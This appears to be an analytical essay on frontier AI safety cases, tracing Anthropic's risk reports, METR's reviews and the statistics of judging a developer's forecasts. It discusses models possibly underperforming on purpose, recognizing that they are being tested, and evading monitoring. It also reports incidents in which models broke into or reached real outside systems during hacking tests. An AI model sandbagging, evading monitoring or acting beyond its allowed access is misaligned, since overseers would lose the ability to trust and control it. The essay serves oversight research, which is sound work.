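| The tests of secretive behaviour detect the abilities that matter | A new method that cuts a model's failure rate on any of them to less than half of Opus 4's |
| The model isn't much weaker than its size and training would suggest | Ability at risky tasks that peaks early in training and then declines without a clear explanation |

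Anthropic decided that the case covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognize that they were being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the case didn't cover the company's newest models on the day of publication. Anthropic deserves credit for setting limits and reporting that its own products fell outside them. But it stopped collecting most of its evidence on 20 August, and about six weeks later it released a model that the case didn't cover.

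Once a new model exists, a company can check most of these conditions by testing it. It needs a forecast earlier, when it decides whether to start training or whether to let staff use an unfinished version.

The assumption in the last row makes the forecast a safety check. A model that does much worse than expected may have trained badly, or it may be underperforming deliberately. Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR disagreed, partly because pretending could mislead researchers about the long-term trend. A company will reliably notice such a shortfall only if it recorded a clear expectation beforehand.

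### METR's later reviews

METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks counted as complex, and that Opus 4 might be capable of simple misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems, but the published one listed three, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public report to match the second version.

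By 2026 the evidence that models lacked dangerous capabilities was becoming weaker. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of independent work had become so easy that they no longer showed what the model couldn't do, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 had been a random sample and had said that the model was incapable, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (with 95% confidence). Calibrated answers to such questions are also hard to get, as METR noted from its own earlier research, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that more basic problem. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

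In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a safety case has to justify a decision at the time the company makes it, and evidence from after the release couldn't do that.

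METR soon had the same difficulty with its own tests. In June, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. A small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. When tests cannot establish an upper limit, an inability argument becomes largely a forecast from a trend, even when an outsider makes it.

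Anthropic published its next risk report, which is 186 pages long, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but less confidently, because its best tests no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, and it lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

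In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

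A safety case that rests mainly on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each improvement in the models, even if the safeguards stay the same. The developer then has a greater need for accurate forecasts of ability, but its tests are becoming less useful for making them.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time drawing on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic underestimated its models, which is the error that matters most for safety. METR didn't claim to have established this, and Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research in the same Risk Report, which makes the decision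 harder to compare with earlier ones.

METR has therefore agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of these reviews. Its agreement is useful because its staff saw evidence that the public didn't and were willing to criticize the reasoning. But the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove the conclusions right. If the risk of catastrophe had been 2%, which few people would call low, in each of four separate periods, the chance of getting through all four safely would still have been 92%.

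In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, the company admitted that its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. This should make OpenAI's assumptions easier to find and challenge, at least for its own reviewers. But METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company can write a detailed safety case whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion.

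### What three correct warnings can establish

In three cases, Anthropic or OpenAI warned that its models would soon need stronger safeguards for biology or hacking, and added them within about three months. Suppose, generously, that all three count as correct forecasts and were independent. A developer whose warnings come true with probability p has a p³ chance of getting all three right, which equals 5% when p is 0.37. At the usual 95% standard (one-sided), we therefore can't rule out that only 37% of such warnings come true. If a fourth warning had turned out wrong, this lower bound would be 25%.

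These were few, and all were warnings of danger. Someone relying on a safety case wants to know how often the company is wrong when it calls a model safe. If that miss rate is m, the chance of n independent calls without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The table gives how many calls without a miss are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below each level.

| Miss rate to rule out | Calls needed if none is a miss | Calls needed if one is a miss |
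|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A company that made 30 such calls a year would need about ten years without a mistake to show that its miss rate was below 1%. Even that is too optimistic, because calls about the same model depend on the same staff, methods and assumptions. If the errors in any two of n calls have a correlation of r, the calls contain roughly as much information as

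n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 300 calls and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten.

Easy predictions can also make a company's record look better than it is. If only three of 300 models were dangerous, a company that called every model safe would be right 99% of the time and would miss all three. To show directly that it catches at least 99% of dangerous models, it would need to test its predictions on about 300 of them, which it should not try to collect. A more practical option is to forecast similar but harmless abilities, such as repairing a certain kind of software, though skill at those forecasts may not carry over completely to dangerous abilities.

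A company can make some safety cases with fewer than 300 precedents, because it also has direct evidence about the model. For example, a model that can't do simple arithmetic won't run a secret research programme, whatever its developer's record. The calculation matters when the direct evidence isn't enough and the company asks people to trust its judgement, as Anthropic did when it relied on the survey of its staff.

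### Two views of a developer's word

Developers have a strong case for being believed. They see test results months before anyone else, and in games their knowledge of recent progress often made them better judges than the experts. They issued their threshold warnings before the decisions those warnings concerned. They have also acted on their concerns when it cost them money. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei listed choices by Anthropic that he considered good for safety and commercially costly, including strong restrictions on biology. An outsider who distrusted the company's conclusions would still need the company's data to reach better ones. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, based their critical review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

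The opposing view is that a developer judges its own work and is good at predicting the wrong quantities for a safety case. It writes the forecast, chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. It can predict a language model's loss very accurately and its average score on many tests fairly well, but a safety case depends on the most that a determined user could achieve, or on how the model behaves in a rare situation, and an average can hide both. Superhuman Go programs with accurate ratings lost almost every game to opponents that exploited their weakness. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities despite its tests.

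Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, adds that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra (2026) also points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. If this is right, even an honest company can't build a track record, because nothing that happens could prove its claims wrong.

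The consequences of a failed safety case have also become less certain at Anthropic. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the company's revised policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance. Amodei, answering this among other complaints, defended the change as necessary flexibility. A company that is freer to proceed after a bad result has less reason to fear one, which might make its assessments more honest, but those assessments then give outsiders less protection.

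Treating warnings and reassurances differently makes the two views easier to reconcile. A developer's word can be enough for a warning, particularly when the developer knows more than anyone else, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed danger. A reassurance needs much stronger support, and developers have their shortest track record with reassurances. Costly precautions show that a company takes seriously the dangers it recognizes, but not that it is able to recognize them.

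### Possible remedies

The easiest improvement would be for companies to register forecasts before training begins. OpenAI came close with GPT-4's coding results, registering its forecasts before training finished and using only information from before training began. Marin publishes forecasts of loss before each big run, but there seems to be no published example for a dangerous ability. A company would need to fix the tests and conditions in advance and state the probability that the model will reach each warning score. If the numbers are commercially sensitive, it could leave a sealed copy with an outsider. Registered forecasts would also give Anthropic a firm basis for deciding whether a model is suspiciously weaker than expected.

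Someone other than the developer should score the forecasts, and the choice of scoring rule matters more for forecasts of danger than for forecasts of a chess match. Suppose a company believes the chance of danger is 5% but announces 1%. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0491, which is only 3% worse, so the score hardly discourages it from understating small risks. A logarithmic score works better. It gives a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. The same understatement raises the expected penalty from 0.199 to 0.240, or 21%, and a forecaster who called something impossible would get an infinite penalty if it happened.

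METR comes closest to an outside scorer, but it has reviewed arguments about existing models and hasn't scored forecasts. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can criticize a release but can't stop it. The May and October reviews are evidence that its ties haven't made it uncritical. Legislation could make outside assessors less dependent on the companies they assess. OpenAI supports two such California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

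The terms of METR's work have improved. For the October review of misalignment risk, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. In mid-October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers must trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself considered ambiguous. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much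 of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators.

Preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in a developer's own checks before the reviewers reach any conclusions. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. It had a strong reason to find every case, but while assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

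Independent forecasters with inside access would have the developer's information but fewer of its incentives. METR has tried this kind of access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But nobody seems to have published a set of probabilities about a company's next model from forecasters who have seen the company's private results and have a measured record of accuracy. Inside information could change their forecasts a lot, judging by how much the FrontierMath forecasts rose after OpenAI announced o3's score.

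Companies can also leave wider margins, as they already do when they add safeguards to models they can't show to be harmless. The right margin depends on how far off their forecasts usually are. Suppose a company's errors in forecasting a test score are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. To keep the chance of crossing a danger level below 1%, it should proceed only if its forecast is at least 23 points below that level. If it estimated that average and standard deviation from only five past forecasts, it needs a margin of about 41 points.

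A company that leaves a margin of 41 points will restrict many harmless models. Margins also protect only against errors in what the test measures, and no margin in KataGo's rating would have revealed its weakness to the ring attack. But where the test measures the right thing, a company that keeps records can safely leave a smaller margin. With 30 past forecasts instead of five, and the same typical error, it would need about 25 points.
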